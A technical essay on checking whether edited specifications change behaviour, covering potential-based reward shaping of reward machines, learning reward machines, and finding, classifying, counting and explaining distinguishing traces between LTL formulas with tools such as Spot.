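Equal policies allow much more. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied a method called potential-based shaping, which gives the agent extra rewards along the way without changing which policies are optimal. It assigns a number Φ, the potential, to each state. Toro Icarte and colleagues apply it to the states of a reward machine. If a step leads from state u to state u′ and originally pays r, it now pays

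r′ = r + γΦ(u′) − Φ(u)

Over T steps, the discounted extras add up to γᵀΦ(u_T) − Φ(u₀), because the intermediate terms cancel. The first term is zero if the episode ends in a state with potential 0, and it shrinks to zero if the episode never ends. Either way, every policy's return changes by −Φ(u₀), so the ranking of policies stays the same.

### Paying for the coffee instead of the delivery

To shape the old coffee machine, let carrying have potential 1 and the other two states potential 0. With γ = 0.9, the rewards become:

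| Step | Old reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| start to carrying | 0 | 0.9 |
| carrying to carrying | 0 | −0.1 |
| carrying to done | 1 | 0 |
| start to start, done to done | 0 | 0 |

The shortest distinguishing sequence is now a single event, coffee, for which the old machine gives a reward of 0 and the new one gives 0.9. The new machine also gives no reward for the delivery. A reviewer might reasonably fear that the robot will collect coffee and never deliver it.

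But a robot that fetches coffee at step 0 and then carries it forever loses 0.1 at every later step. With discounting, these losses total 0.9, so its return is 0, just as under the old machine. If it delivers the coffee at step 1, its return is 0.9 under both machines. The sequence by itself proves only that the rewards have changed. The reviewer should also conclude that the optimal policies have not, provided that episodes end only in done.

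The condition on endings matters because if an episode stops while the robot is still carrying coffee, the potential added to its return is never subtracted. Suppose carrying had potential 2 and every episode lasted two steps. Fetching coffee and delivering it would return 0.9, but fetching it and waiting would return 1.62, so the best policy would be to keep the coffee.

Toro Icarte and colleagues have an even more alarming example. Their original coffee machine ends the episode without a reward if the robot breaks a decoration. They shape it with an automatically computed potential, and the shaped machine gives a reward of 0.9 for breaking a decoration before the robot has any coffee. It also gives 0.09 for each step without progress before the coffee, which comes to a discounted total of 0.9 if the robot does nothing forever. Breaking a decoration is therefore still worth exactly as much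 as doing nothing. They would have preferred to give bad endings a different potential from good ones, but the theorem requires all terminal states to have the same potential.

Optimal policies are what a perfect learner would end up with, but real training may turn out differently. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a shaped learner makes the same updates as an unshaped one that starts from different estimates of the value of each action. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' experiments, shaping helped in most grid-world comparisons but not in the continuous domains. A team that has approved a shaping change may therefore still want to retrain and test the agent.

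### Checking whether a change is shaping

A program can test for shaping using the same product. Each reachable pair of states gets an unknown potential, and each arrow from a pair p to a pair p′ gives a linear equation:

new reward − old reward = γΦ(p′) − Φ(p)

Terminal pairs have potential 0. If the equations have a solution, the change is shaping and the optimal policies stay the same in every environment, as long as the endings meet the condition above.

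The equations have no solution for the rewrite that returns to the start. Each of the four pairs has an arrow back to itself on which both machines give a reward of 0. The equation for that arrow is 0 = 0.9Φ(p) − Φ(p), so Φ(p) must be 0 for every pair. The rewards would then have to be equal on every arrow, but they differ by 1 on the last office event.

When there is no solution, the policies may still be the same. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also covers changes of scale, such as multiplying every reward by 10, which don't change the optimal policies. It shows that any other transformation may lead to suboptimal policies unless we know more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends this by describing all the transformations that preserve optimal policies.

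The change is real in the coffee case because, after the first delivery, the old machine rewards all behaviours equally, while the rewritten one rewards fetching more coffee. The first delivery may also change, because a more distant office could be the better choice if it has a second coffee machine next to it.

The same ambiguity limits what anyone can learn by watching an agent. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) infers reward machines from an agent's policy instead of its rewards. A method given only optimal policies could not tell the old coffee machine from the shaped one.

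### Tolerances and noise

Rewards are real numbers, and comparing them exactly can produce differences that nobody intended. In Python, 0.1 + 0.2 does not equal 0.3, so two machines that compute the same reward in different ways may appear to differ. Using exact fractions avoids this, but otherwise the search needs a tolerance.

A small tolerance per step can still allow a large difference in return. If two machines' rewards differ by at most ε at each step, their returns can differ by up to ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 1, which equals the return from an immediate coffee delivery.

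Differences within the tolerance can also accumulate across versions. With a tolerance of 0.1, a reward can change from 0 to 0.06 to 0.12 without failing a check, even though the first and last values differ by more than 0.1. A team that compares each version only with the previous one can therefore miss a large change, so it should also compare each new version with the last one that a person approved.

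Noise in the observed rewards is a different problem, because the same arrow may give a slightly different reward each time. If noise can move a reward by at most ε in either direction, two observations of the same arrow differ by at most 2ε. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) uses this limit to decide when to change the machine's structure. If the current machine assigns two rewards more than 2ε apart to the same arrow, no machine with the same states and arrows can fit both, so the algorithm has to find a new structure. It can handle smaller errors by re-estimating the average reward on each arrow. A reviewer would also want to know whether a repair corrects a number or redesigns the machine.

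### Learning a machine from disagreements

In many tasks nobody has written the reward machine down, and the agent just receives rewards. Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, learn the machine and the policy together:

1. Start with a guess, called the hypothesis machine.
2. Let the agent practise for an episode, using the hypothesis to guide its learning, and record the letters and the rewards it actually receives.
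3. If the hypothesis would have paid differently on those letters, add the record to a list of counterexamples.
4. Find the smallest machine that agrees with every counterexample, make it the new hypothesis and continue.

Each counterexample is a distinguishing sequence for the hypothesis and the unknown true machine. It records a whole episode, so it may be much longer than the shortest such sequence. We can cut it off after the first reward on which the two machines differ, and it will still distinguish them.

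Suppose the hypothesis is the old coffee machine and the true machine is the one that returns to the start. Only an episode with at least two deliveries can reveal the error. An agent that has learned from the hypothesis has no reason to fetch a second coffee, so it will find the error only through random exploration. Xu and colleagues' proof relies on such exploration eventually reaching every possible sequence.

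The guarantee also requires long episodes. Xu and colleagues prove that the method converges to an optimal policy if episodes have at least 2^(|M|+1) · (|A| + 1) − 1 steps, where |M| is the number of environment states and |A| the number of states in the true machine. For their office, a 9-by-12 grid, that is more than 10³² steps, but they used episodes of 1,000. They also replaced the search for the smallest machine, which is computationally hard, with a faster method that has no such guarantee. The agent still learned optimal policies in the office within 150,000 training steps, while two other methods reached only 60% of the optimal reward within 200,000.

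A disagreement may come from errors in the letters rather than in the machine. In *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022), the agent is unsure which events are happening where. Two journeys can then produce the same recorded letters even though, because of obstacles, only one ends in a reward. No reward machine can match both, since it always gives the same reward for the same letters. A learner that keeps trying to match them may build larger and larger machines without succeeding.

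Recent work also compares and combines reward machines for other purposes. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) checks a machine by testing whether its runs agree with the categories assigned to a set of traces. This check can miss differences that the traces don't cover, so both coffee machines would pass if no trace contained a second delivery. *Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information* (2025) defines bisimilarity for reward machines, along with a product for tasks that several agents share. That product gives a reward of 1 when all the component machines have reached terminal states. It can't be used to find differences because that requires keeping both rewards.

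## Choosing which traces to show

Two versions that differ usually have infinitely many distinguishing traces, and a reviewer will look at only a few of them. The first one that a tool returns may be a poor choice, even if it is the shortest. Rewrite A, which replaces U by W in the old robot rule, has exactly one distinguishing trace of length 1:

cycle{ {alarm, stop} }

This trace proves that the versions differ. But the alarm in it never stops, and a reader who knows that the siren switches itself off after a minute may decide that the trace can't happen and approve the rewrite.

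The endless alarm is incidental, because rewrite A is about resets. A longer trace makes this clearer:

alarm & stop & !reset; cycle{!alarm & stop & !reset}

Suppose the alarm sounds once, the robot stops, and the reset never comes. This accident is believable, for instance at night when the building is empty. But a search for the shortest trace will never return it, because it has length 2 and a shorter trace exists.

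### Ruling out impossible traces

If some traces can't happen, we can describe how the environment behaves in a further formula E and add it to the search. A new-only trace then has to satisfy

new ∧ ¬old ∧ E

and an old-only trace has to satisfy old ∧ ¬new ∧ E. The rest of the procedure stays the same, with an automaton for E as a third member of the product. If a team already has a model of the machine and its surroundings, such as a state machine from a simulator, the model can take the place of E.

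For the siren, E could be GF ¬alarm, "the alarm is silent infinitely often". This leaves three lassos of length 2 for rewrite A. One is the lasso above, and in the other two the alarm sounds at every other step. If E instead requires that the alarm sound at most once, only the lasso above remains.

A different siren would reverse the choice. Many alarms keep sounding until somebody resets them:

G((alarm ∧ ¬reset) → X alarm)

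With this siren, the endless alarm is what would happen if nobody came, and the two-step trace is impossible. Neither the old rule nor the rewrite specifies which kind of siren the robot has, so a tool can't pick the realistic trace without more information.

Many constraints concern a single step, because some events exclude each other. Dong (2020), in *Question on LTL to buechi automata*, asked the Spot mailing list about a program whose inputs and outputs come one at a time. Spot's automaton had an arrow that required an input and an output at the same step. Duret-Lutz replied that Spot treats propositions like electric signals, any number of which can be on at once. If the events exclude each other, the formula has to say so, and Spot's command-line tool ltlfilt can write the constraint:

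```sh
ltlfilt -f 'G(alarm -> (stop U reset))' --exclusive-ap=alarm,reset
```

This joins the old rule by "and" to G(!(alarm & reset)). A longer list of propositions gives one such condition for each pair.

The option implements a method that Blahoudek, Duret-Lutz and colleagues describe in *On Refinement of Büchi Automata for Explicit Model Checking*. Their constraint can be any condition on a single step, such as that x = 5 and x > 10 are never both true. They wanted to speed up model checking, and the extra information usually made the automata smaller. Spot solved 3,286 tasks both with and without the constraint, and adding it produced an automaton with fewer states in 1,722 of them and more states in 13.

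When comparing two versions, it is safer to add the constraint once to the whole search than to each version separately. The page for Spot's *ltlfilt* explains that the option adds its condition if any of the listed propositions occur in the formula. If a rewrite no longer mentioned the alarm or the reset, the option would constrain the old version but not the new one. Traces that break the constraint could then show up as new-only traces. In Python, with `old` and `new` as formulas, the safer search is:

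```python
env = spot.formula('G!(alarm & reset)')
query = spot.formula.And([new, spot.formula.Not(old), env])
print(query.translate().accepting_word())  # new-only, if env holds
```

### When an assumption hides a change

Suppose a team uses this constraint to check rewrite B, which puts an X before the bracket. The search then finds no old-only traces, so rewrite B looks like a weakening, although it is incomparable with the old rule.

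This is because every old-only trace of rewrite B has an alarm and a reset at the same step. Where rewrite B fails at an alarm in such a trace, the old rule still holds, so either the reset comes at that step, or the robot stands still and stop U reset is true at the next step. The second case would satisfy rewrite B, so the reset must come at the same step as the alarm. If a person can press reset as the alarm goes off, the team has missed that she will have to press it again under rewrite B.

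An assumption about people can do even more damage, however harmless it sounds. Assuming that somebody in a well-run factory always presses reset eventually (GF reset) rules out every new-only trace of rewrite A, because none of them has a reset after the unanswered alarm. Rewrite A is then equivalent to the old rule, because the team has assumed what the old rule required and rewrite A no longer requires.

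A good precaution is to run each search with and without the assumption E. If only the search without E finds a trace, the accurate result is "no difference as long as E holds", and the reviewer should see both E and the trace it ruled out. Somebody who knows the machine can then judge the assumption.

It also helps to check that E doesn't contradict itself or the rules, because no trace can satisfy a contradictory E, so any two specifications would look equivalent. Blahoudek and colleagues recommend using their constraints to catch a related mistake. Among 1,917 tasks in which the system had no error, Spot found 384 where no trace could satisfy both the formula and the constraint, so checking the system had been pointless. Most of their formulas were random, so real specifications probably have this problem less often.

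### One trace for each kind of change

A single edit may also make several independent changes, and one trace may show only one of them. Suppose somebody combines the two rewrites:

G(alarm → X(stop W reset))

The only distinguishing trace of length 1 is again cycle{ {alarm, stop} }. A reviewer who sees it learns that the reset may never come, but not that the robot may now move when the alarm sounds. Excluding only this trace and searching again doesn't help much, because the next result could be the same behaviour with a quiet step in front.

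So the search should exclude everything of the same kind. Here the kind is "after some alarm, the robot stands still forever and no reset comes", which is F(alarm ∧ G(stop ∧ ¬reset)). We add the negation of this formula to the search and repeat:

| Search for new-only traces | What it excludes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | cycle{ {alarm, stop} } |
| 2 | an alarm after which the robot stands still forever with no reset | {alarm} ; cycle{ {reset} } |
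| 3 | the same, and also an alarm at which the robot moves and nobody presses reset | nothing |

Because search 3 finds nothing, every new-only trace of the combined rewrite is of one of these two kinds. One old-only trace is enough, such as {alarm, reset} ; cycle{ ∅ }, because every old-only trace has an alarm and a reset at the same step. Three traces therefore represent every kind of difference the edit makes, and the reviewer can stop looking for more.

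*Summarizing Semantic Model Differences*, an October 2011 workshop paper by Maoz, Ringert and Rumpe, applies the same idea to diagrams. It divides the diff witnesses into classes and shows one witness from each. For the company diagram, the class depends on which types of object appear in the witness. The new version allows four classes of company that the old one forbids: managers alone, managers with employees, managers with tasks, and all three together.

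To find these, their program runs the solver, adds a condition that excludes the whole class of the witness it returns, and repeats until the solver finds no more witnesses. In the opposite direction there were three classes, so the solver ran four times. Without the classes, they had stopped each search after 20 witnesses. Unlike the LTL search above, this search covers only companies up to a chosen size, so larger companies could reveal further classes.

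How coarse to make the classes is a matter of judgement. Maoz and colleagues give the example of a flowchart for reserving tickets, where two versions differ on 72 traces, one for each combination of 12 ticket numbers and six orders of three actions. Grouping by the order of the actions leaves six traces, and ignoring the order leaves one. A single trace is convenient, but it can't show that the accounts can come either before or after the reservation, which may matter to a reviewer. Maoz and colleagues acknowledge this loss of information.

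For temporal logic, somebody has to define what makes two traces similar. *Counterexample Classification* (Vick, Kang and Tripakis, 2021) lets the user supply the building blocks of that definition. In its introductory example, Alice and Bob exchange messages while Eve listens. Eve can read a secret in infinitely many ways, which fall into two classes: somebody sends the secret unencrypted, or somebody sends it encrypted after Eve has broken the key. On two variants of a well-known security protocol, the tool reduced hundreds of thousands of counterexamples to a handful of classes that matched known attacks.

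Their classes may overlap, so they define a canonical counterexample as one that belongs to exactly one class. The same requirement is sensible for distinguishing traces. The trace {alarm} ; cycle{ {alarm, stop} } is a new-only trace of the combined rewrite in which the robot moves at the first alarm and also waits forever after the later ones, so a reviewer might notice one of these behaviors and overlook the other.

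Repeated searching ends only if finitely many classes cover the whole difference set, so it may never end if each class contains a single trace. Classes that are too wide can hide changes. If we had excluded every trace that contains an alarm, search 2 would have found nothing, and we would have missed the robot's freedom to move at the alarm. A reviewer therefore needs to see how the classes are defined as well as one trace from each. If she stops before a search finds nothing, there may be other kinds of change that she hasn't seen.

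### Starting from minimal traces

The problem of choosing what to show also arises with tools that generate examples of a model. Alloy, a widely used modelling tool, finds its examples with a SAT solver. *Abstract Alloy Instances* (2023) calls the order in which Alloy shows them "effectively random" and notes that there may be hundreds or thousands. *Exploring Scenario Exploration*, by Macedo, Cunha and Guimarães, says that users should ideally be able to control how they move between examples, so that they reach the interesting ones quickly.

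*Aluminum* (Nelson, Saghafi and colleagues, 2013) presents a modified version of Alloy that shows only minimal scenarios, which contain no more than is necessary. The user can then add something to a scenario and see what the model allows with that addition, or go back. Aluminum can also list the possible additions.

We can use the same idea for traces by treating each true proposition at each step as a fact. A distinguishing trace is then minimal if changing any of its true values to false would remove the difference. By this standard, the two-step trace for rewrite A is better than the trace with the endless alarm, because its alarm is true only once. Without that one alarm, both versions would accept the trace, and if the robot ever moved, both would reject it.

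For rewrite B, the new-only trace {alarm} ; cycle{ {reset} } has a reset at every step from step 1 onwards, but one reset is enough. The minimal version is

{alarm} ; {reset} ; cycle{ ∅ }

This trace is one step longer but simpler, with one alarm and one reset. Minimal traces aren't unique, since the alarm could also come at step 1 or step 2, so a reasonable default is to show the shortest of them. The reader studies discussed later address whether people understand minimal examples better.

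A user can test what matters by adding facts. Suppose she adds that the robot stands still at step 0. The old rule now accepts the trace, so the tool has to restore the difference by adding a second alarm, at which the robot moves. The user may suspect, correctly, that every new-only trace needs an alarm at which the robot moves, but the examples don't prove it. *The Power of ‘‘Why’’ and ‘‘Why Not’’* (Nelson, Danas and colleagues, 2017) points out that a single scenario shows only what is possible, and users have to work out what might be necessary. To prove her suspicion, she can exclude such alarms and check that the search finds nothing.

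### Counting distinguishing traces

A reviewer may also want to know how large a change is. Counting distinguishing traces could show this, but the count needs a limit on length. In *Counting Models of Linear-time Temporal Logic*, Finkbeiner and Torfah explain that a formula has either no finite models or infinitely many, because writing out the repeating part of a model once more gives another model. They therefore count lassos of a fixed length.

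The running time of their algorithm grows linearly with the length of the lassos but can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. The algorithm also works only for safety formulas, whose violations always show up after finitely many steps. The old robot rule isn't a safety formula, because it requires the reset to happen eventually.

*The Complexity of Counting Models of Linear-time Temporal Logic* (Torfah and Zimmermann, 2014) covers all of LTL, but its method amounts to checking every lasso of the given length, so it is practical only for short lassos. It counts pairs of a stem and a cycle, so it can count the same trace more than once. A trace can also appear more than once in the output of Spot's autwords.

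For rewrite B, the search for its shortest traces has already given the count at length 2, which is 16 of the 128 lassos. None of these traces has a shorter form, so each counts only once. Here are the counts for both rewrites up to length 3:

| Length | All lassos | Rewrite A, new-only | Rewrite B, old-only | Rewrite B, new-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 128 | 11 | 8 | 8 |
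| 3 | 1,536 | 85 | 130 | 150 |

At length 1, only rewrite A seems to change anything, but at length 3, rewrite B has more than three times as many distinguishing lassos as rewrite A. Which change is bigger therefore depends on the length at which we stop counting.

Environment constraints also affect the counts. If an alarm and a reset can't occur at the same step, rewrite B has 6 distinguishing lassos among the 72 of length 2, and all 6 are new-only.

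Still, counting is useful for ranking many candidates. *Automated Repair of Unrealisable LTL Specifications Guided by Model Counting* (Brizzio, Sánchez and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that repairs specifications no system can implement. The tool looks for repairs that resemble the original in both text and behaviour, and it uses model counting to estimate how much behaviour each repair preserves or removes. An approximate count is enough to guide this kind of search.

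A small measured distance between two specifications is very weak evidence that a change is harmless. *A Metric for Linear Temporal Logic* (Íncer Romeo, Lohstroh and colleagues, 2018) defines the size of a formula as the share of all traces that satisfy it, and uses this to measure the distance between formulas. The metric gives every trace equal weight by design, so a trace in which a robot injures somebody counts no more than one in which it stops a step late.

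Their measure also extends to infinite traces, and there it fails to detect rewrite A altogether. When φ and ψ have no propositions in common, and we write ν for the share, their formula for "until" is

ν(φ U ψ) = ν(ψ) / (1 − ν(φ)(1 − ν(ψ)))

Stop and reset are each true in half of all letters, so stop U reset has size 0.5 / (1 − 0.25) = 2/3. The formula stop W reset also accepts traces where the robot stands still forever and no reset comes. Stop is true and reset is false in a quarter of all letters, so the share of traces where this holds at every step is one in 4,096 after six steps and 0 over infinitely many. The two formulas therefore have the same size, and the distance between them is 0, although they aren't equivalent.

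The whole old rule also has size 0, because one letter in eight has an alarm with neither a stop nor a reset, and almost every infinite trace eventually contains such a letter. Replacing the rule with "false", which would forbid the robot to do anything, would therefore also count as a change of distance 0.

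## Displaying a trace and explaining why the verdicts differ

Under rewrite B, a reset at the same step as the alarm no longer counts. One of the shortest old-only traces shows this, but how easily a reviewer notices it depends on the display. In Spot's text notation the trace is

alarm & reset; cycle{!alarm & !reset}

This form leaves out "stop", whose value is free at both steps. It is compact and a program can parse it, so it suits log files and bug reports. But a reader who wants to follow one proposition over time has to find it in every step, which is tedious with ten propositions and thirty steps.

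In a table, each proposition has its own row:

| Proposition | Step 0 | Step 1, repeated forever |
|---|---|---|
| alarm | true | false |
| stop | either | either |
| reset | true | false |

It's now easy to look up any value, and the free values are explicit. Changes are harder to spot, because "true" and "false" look much alike in a long row. A timing diagram, the usual display in hardware design, draws each proposition as a line that is high when it is true:

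```
        |  stem  | cycle  | cycle  |
alarm   |‾‾‾‾‾‾‾‾|________|________|
stop    |........|........|........|   (either value)
reset   |‾‾‾‾‾‾‾‾|________|________|
```

Here we can see at once that the alarm and the reset coincide and that neither happens again. But the diagram has a right-hand edge, so a reader may think the behaviour ends there. Spot draws the cycle twice to suggest repetition. *Explaining Counterexamples Using Causality* (Beer, Ben-David and colleagues) describes a verification platform, RuleBase PE, that adds a signal named LOOP, which rises where the cycle begins. Separate lines for each proposition also can't show a condition that links two of them, such as "p or q", so a tool has to choose one of the alternatives before drawing.

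The fourth form is a path through an automaton. The old rule's automaton has the states clear and waiting, and an automaton for rewrite B can use the same two names. The difference is that in rewrite B's automaton, any alarm leads from clear to waiting, even if there is a reset at the same step. If the robot moves throughout, the paths are:

| Step | Letter | Old rule | Rewrite B |
|---|---|---|---|
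| 0 | {alarm, reset} | clear to clear | clear to waiting |
| 1 | ∅ | clear to clear | no arrow, so the run stops |

This is the only one of the four forms that shows anything about the rules themselves. It shows that after step 0, rewrite B is still waiting for a reset and the old rule isn't. But it shows time poorly. In the old rule's automaton, every step of the trace follows the same arrow from clear to itself, so highlighting the path colours only that arrow and doesn't show that step 0 was different from the rest.

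The path also depends on values that don't affect the verdict. If the robot stands still from step 1 onwards, rewrite B's run stays in waiting forever instead of stopping. The verdict is the same, but a reader who sees only one of these paths may think it is the only way to fail.

### Spot's compare tab and notebook drawings

Duret-Lutz describes Spot's web application as a single page with tabs for translating, studying, comparing and simplifying formulas. It runs in any standard browser, including on a tablet, but sends the formulas to a server. A company with confidential rules could run the application on its own machines, since the source code is public.

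Duret-Lutz intends the compare tab for students, who can change a formula, look at the new distinguishing words and change it again until none remain. A reviewer who believes that rewrite B only allows a delay can also type in the formula she thinks B means and see whether the tab shows any distinguishing words.

For drawings, Spot has functions for Jupyter notebooks, which combine text, code and pictures. This fragment draws the timing diagram of the old-only trace, then highlights it in two automata:

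```python
import spot
spot.setup()

old = spot.translate('G(alarm -> (stop U reset))')
not_new = spot.translate('!G(alarm -> X(stop U reset))')
word = spot.parse_word('alarm & reset; cycle{!alarm & !reset}')

display(word.show())
for aut in (old, not_new):
    aut.intersecting_run(word.as_automaton()).highlight(5)
    display(aut)
```

The number 5 selects a colour. The second automaton is for the negation of rewrite B, because rewrite B rejects the trace and so its own automaton has no accepting run to highlight.

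Spot's 2026 teaching notebook uses these functions to show why a formula isn't stutter-invariant. It prints a pair of words labelled "Accepted" and "Rejected", then highlights the accepted one. Distinguishing traces need similar labels. The notebook also draws 24 copies of one three-state automaton, each with a different lasso highlighted. This is a good way to get to know an automaton, but a reviewer would have to work out what the pictures have in common.

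Duret-Lutz mentions a recent Spot feature that may help more. It can label each state of a deterministic automaton with the LTL formula that the rest of the trace must satisfy. After {alarm, reset}, the old rule's state would have a label equivalent to the old rule itself, because no requirement is outstanding. Rewrite B's state would have a label equivalent to "stop U reset, and rewrite B", where "stop U reset" is the unmet requirement.

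### Drawing every trace at once

A single trace shows one behaviour, and Li, Gurushankar and colleagues, in *What's in a Name?*, argue that even sets of positive and negative examples aren't enough to understand a formula. Their tool, ltl2timeline, draws all the traces that satisfy it. It works in four stages:

1. Spot translates the formula into a Büchi automaton.
2. The tool turns the automaton into an expression that describes the same traces through sequence, choice and repetition. To do this, it removes one intermediate state at a time and writes the paths through that state onto the remaining arrows.
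3. A fixed list of rules shortens the expression. One of them replaces "r, then r forever" with "r forever".
4. The tool draws the result as timelines.

Each node on a timeline is one step, with a condition that must be true there. An egg-shaped node can repeat any finite number of times, including zero. A grey box repeats forever, and parallel lines are alternatives.

Li and colleagues give the example of "p oscillates every time step", for which people often write one of two formulas:

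G((p ∧ X¬p) ∨ (¬p ∧ Xp))

G((p ∧ X¬p) ∧ (¬p ∧ Xp))

The tool draws two timelines for the first, one starting with p and one with ¬p. For the second it draws only the word "start", because no trace satisfies it.

A team could also give the tool a formula for the difference, such as "rewrite A and not the old rule". One correct timeline starts with any finite number of quiet steps and answered alarms, followed by a step with alarm ∧ stop ∧ ¬reset and then a grey box with stop ∧ ¬reset. This timeline covers every new-only trace of rewrite A, while a lasso covers one. The tool might draw a more complicated timeline, since its rules don't always produce the simplest expression.

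Size is the main limit. Li and colleagues tested 91 formulas, six from a NASA air traffic project and 85 from a collection of examples. Their tool produced a manageable drawing for 85 of the 91. Of the other six, four exceeded the 20-second limit and two gave expressions with repetitions nested eight deep. On formulas that describe a binary counter, the timeline grew roughly exponentially with the number of bits, and the tool timed out beyond six bits. Li and colleagues deliberately drew single formulas, because a whole set of requirements can describe a large system. A difference formula combines two rules, so it may be harder to draw than either.

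### Finding the step where the formulas part

Apart from the automaton paths, none of these displays explains why the verdicts differ. The most direct way to find out is to evaluate every subformula at every step, for both versions. Here is the complete table for the old-only trace, with "stop" set to false:

| Part of the rule | Old, step 0 | Old, step 1 | B, step 0 | B, step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
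| alarm | true | false | true | false |
| stop | false | false | false | false |
| reset | true | false | true | false |
| stop U reset | true | false | true | false |
| what an alarm requires | true | false | **false** | false |
| alarm → requirement | true | true | false | true |
| whole rule | true | true | false | true |

Step 1 repeats forever, so two columns per version are enough. The fifth row shows stop U reset for the old rule and X(stop U reset) for rewrite B. The two versions start to differ in this row, at step 0, because the old rule uses the value of stop U reset at step 0 and rewrite B uses its value at step 1.

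We found that cell by reading down the table, but this can mislead on other traces. All versions of the rule accept ∅ ; cycle{ {alarm, stop} ; {stop} ; {reset} }, yet at step 0 the fifth row is false for the old rule and true for rewrite B. This difference has no effect because there is no alarm at that step. It's safer to start at the bottom, with the two verdicts, and at each stage move to a part and a step whose value accounts for the difference.

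The table also relies on matching the parts of the two formulas, which is easy when someone has inserted one X. When a rewrite has a completely different structure, there may be no sensible way to pair the rows, and the reader then needs a separate explanation for each verdict.

### Proof trees

A full table for 20 subformulas and 30 steps has 600 cells per version, and many of the values are irrelevant to the verdict. *Optimal Proofs for LTL on Lasso Words*, by Basin, Bhatt and Traytel, keeps only the values that a proof of the verdict uses. Each explanation is a tree that follows the structure of the formula. One set of proof rules shows that a formula is true at a step, and another shows that it is false. The rules are sound and complete: every provable verdict is correct, and every correct verdict has a proof.

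A tree for rewrite B on the old-only trace looks like this in words:

```
rewrite B is false at step 0
└─ alarm → X(stop U reset) is false at step 0
   ├─ alarm is true at step 0
   └─ X(stop U reset) is false at step 0
      └─ stop U reset is false at step 1
         ├─ reset is false at step 1
         └─ stop is false at step 1
```

The tree for the old rule is just as short. At step 0 the requirement is true because reset is true, at step 1 there is no alarm, and all later steps repeat step 1.

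The same verdict can have several proofs. We could replace the last two lines of the tree with the single statement that reset is false at step 1, since that step repeats forever. This proof is shorter and doesn't depend on whether the robot moves, but the reader has to think about the whole infinite future instead of just one step.

Basin and colleagues let the user choose an order of preference for proofs, such as preferring those with fewer nodes or those whose latest step comes as early as possible. A proof is optimal if no other proof is preferred to it. Their algorithm finds an optimal proof efficiently if the order is monotone, which roughly means that replacing part of a proof with a better part never makes the whole proof worse.

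The choice of order can greatly change the resulting proof. In one of their tests, on a lasso with a cycle of 280 steps, the smallest proof had 11 nodes but referred to step 642, in the third repetition of the cycle. The proof with the earliest last step had 14 nodes and went no further than step 82. An order that combined both criteria found a proof with 11 nodes that also stopped at step 82. In another test, the two orders led to different proofs that an "if–then" statement was true. One showed that the "if" part was false, and the other that the "then" part was true.

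So "optimal" doesn't mean easy to read. For one formula, even the smallest proof had 621 nodes.

### Marking the values that caused a failure

A tool can also explain a verdict by keeping the timing diagram and marking the values responsible. RuleBase PE does this with red dots on every counterexample. Beer and colleagues base the marks on a definition of cause by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl.

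Flipping a value and checking whether the failure disappears is too strict a test of whether that value caused the failure. If a, b and c are all false at step 0, the formula G(a ∧ b ∧ c) fails there, and flipping any one of them leaves it false, so none of them would count as a cause.

The definition therefore has two parts, both applied to the shortest prefix of the trace on which the formula has definitely failed, or to the whole trace if there is no such prefix. A value is critical if, after flipping it, the formula has no longer definitely failed there. A value is a cause if flipping some set of other values, possibly none, makes it critical without removing the failure. In the example, a is a cause because it becomes critical once b and c are true, and b and c are causes by the same argument.

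Only values that count against the formula can be causes, and only such values may go into the set that we flip first. A false value counts against the formula if the proposition appears positively, and a true one does if it appears under a negation or in the "if" part of a rule. An earlier version of the definition, in *Explaining a Counterexample Using Causality* (Beer, Ben-David and colleagues, 2009), allowed any values in the set, which has odd results. Take the formula a U (b U c) on a trace where only a is true at step 0 and nothing is true later. If we flip a at step 0 to false and c at step 1 to true, the formula still fails, but b at step 0 is now critical. That would make it a cause, yet the same report lists it as a non-cause. The published definition avoids this problem because it doesn't let us flip a, whose true value helps the formula.

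Finding the exact causes is NP-complete, so RuleBase PE uses an approximation that takes time linear in the length of the trace and the size of the formula. It marks every cause but sometimes other values too, including b at step 0 in the last example. The marks were exactly right on the formulas from real specifications that Beer and colleagues report. Most calculations took under two seconds, though one formula with nested temporal operators took 70 seconds on a trace of 1,000 steps.

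For a distinguishing trace, we need to explain an acceptance as well as a rejection. We can do this by looking for the causes of failure of the negated old rule. With the robot moving throughout, the two sets of marks are:

| Proposition | Step 0 | Step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| alarm | true: **B rejects** | false: **old accepts** |
| stop | false | false: **B rejects** |
| reset | true: **old accepts** | false: **B rejects** |

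The old rule's marks continue through every later step, since an alarm at any of them would go unanswered.

The value of stop at step 1 is marked even though it is free, and both results are correct. It is marked because the robot's movement makes rewrite B fail as early as step 1. If the robot stood still, rewrite B would still reject the trace, but only because the reset never comes, so the value also counts as free. A display that uses both methods should explain how a value can be both marked and free, or the reader may take it for a bug.

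Marks for the first failure also don't explain later ones. If a rule fails at steps 12 and 15, Beer and colleagues mark only step 12. They consider this the most useful choice, and note that with a small change the algorithm would mark the others.

### Linking the trace to the edit

A reviewer who objects to a behaviour will also want to know which part of the edit to undo. Maoz and Ringert (2018), in *A framework for relating syntactic and semantic model differences*, point out that a list of edits doesn't explain how they affect the model's meaning, while a diff witness doesn't show which edits caused the difference. Their framework, Diffuse, connects the two using what they call necessary, exhibiting and sufficient sets of changes. They apply it to class diagrams, activity diagrams and feature models.

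The idea carries over to the robot rule. Read informally, a set of edits exhibits a difference if making only those edits produces it. An edit is necessary if the difference never appears without it. A set is sufficient if the difference appears whenever we make those edits, whatever other edits we add. The combined rewrite, G(alarm → X(stop W reset)), consists of two edits, so we can try each alone:

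| Trace | Old rule | Only U to W | Only the X | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cycle{ {alarm, stop} } | rejects | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| {alarm} ; cycle{ {reset} } | rejects | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| {alarm} ; cycle{ {stop} } | rejects | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| {alarm, reset} ; cycle{ {stop} } | accepts | accepts | rejects | accepts |

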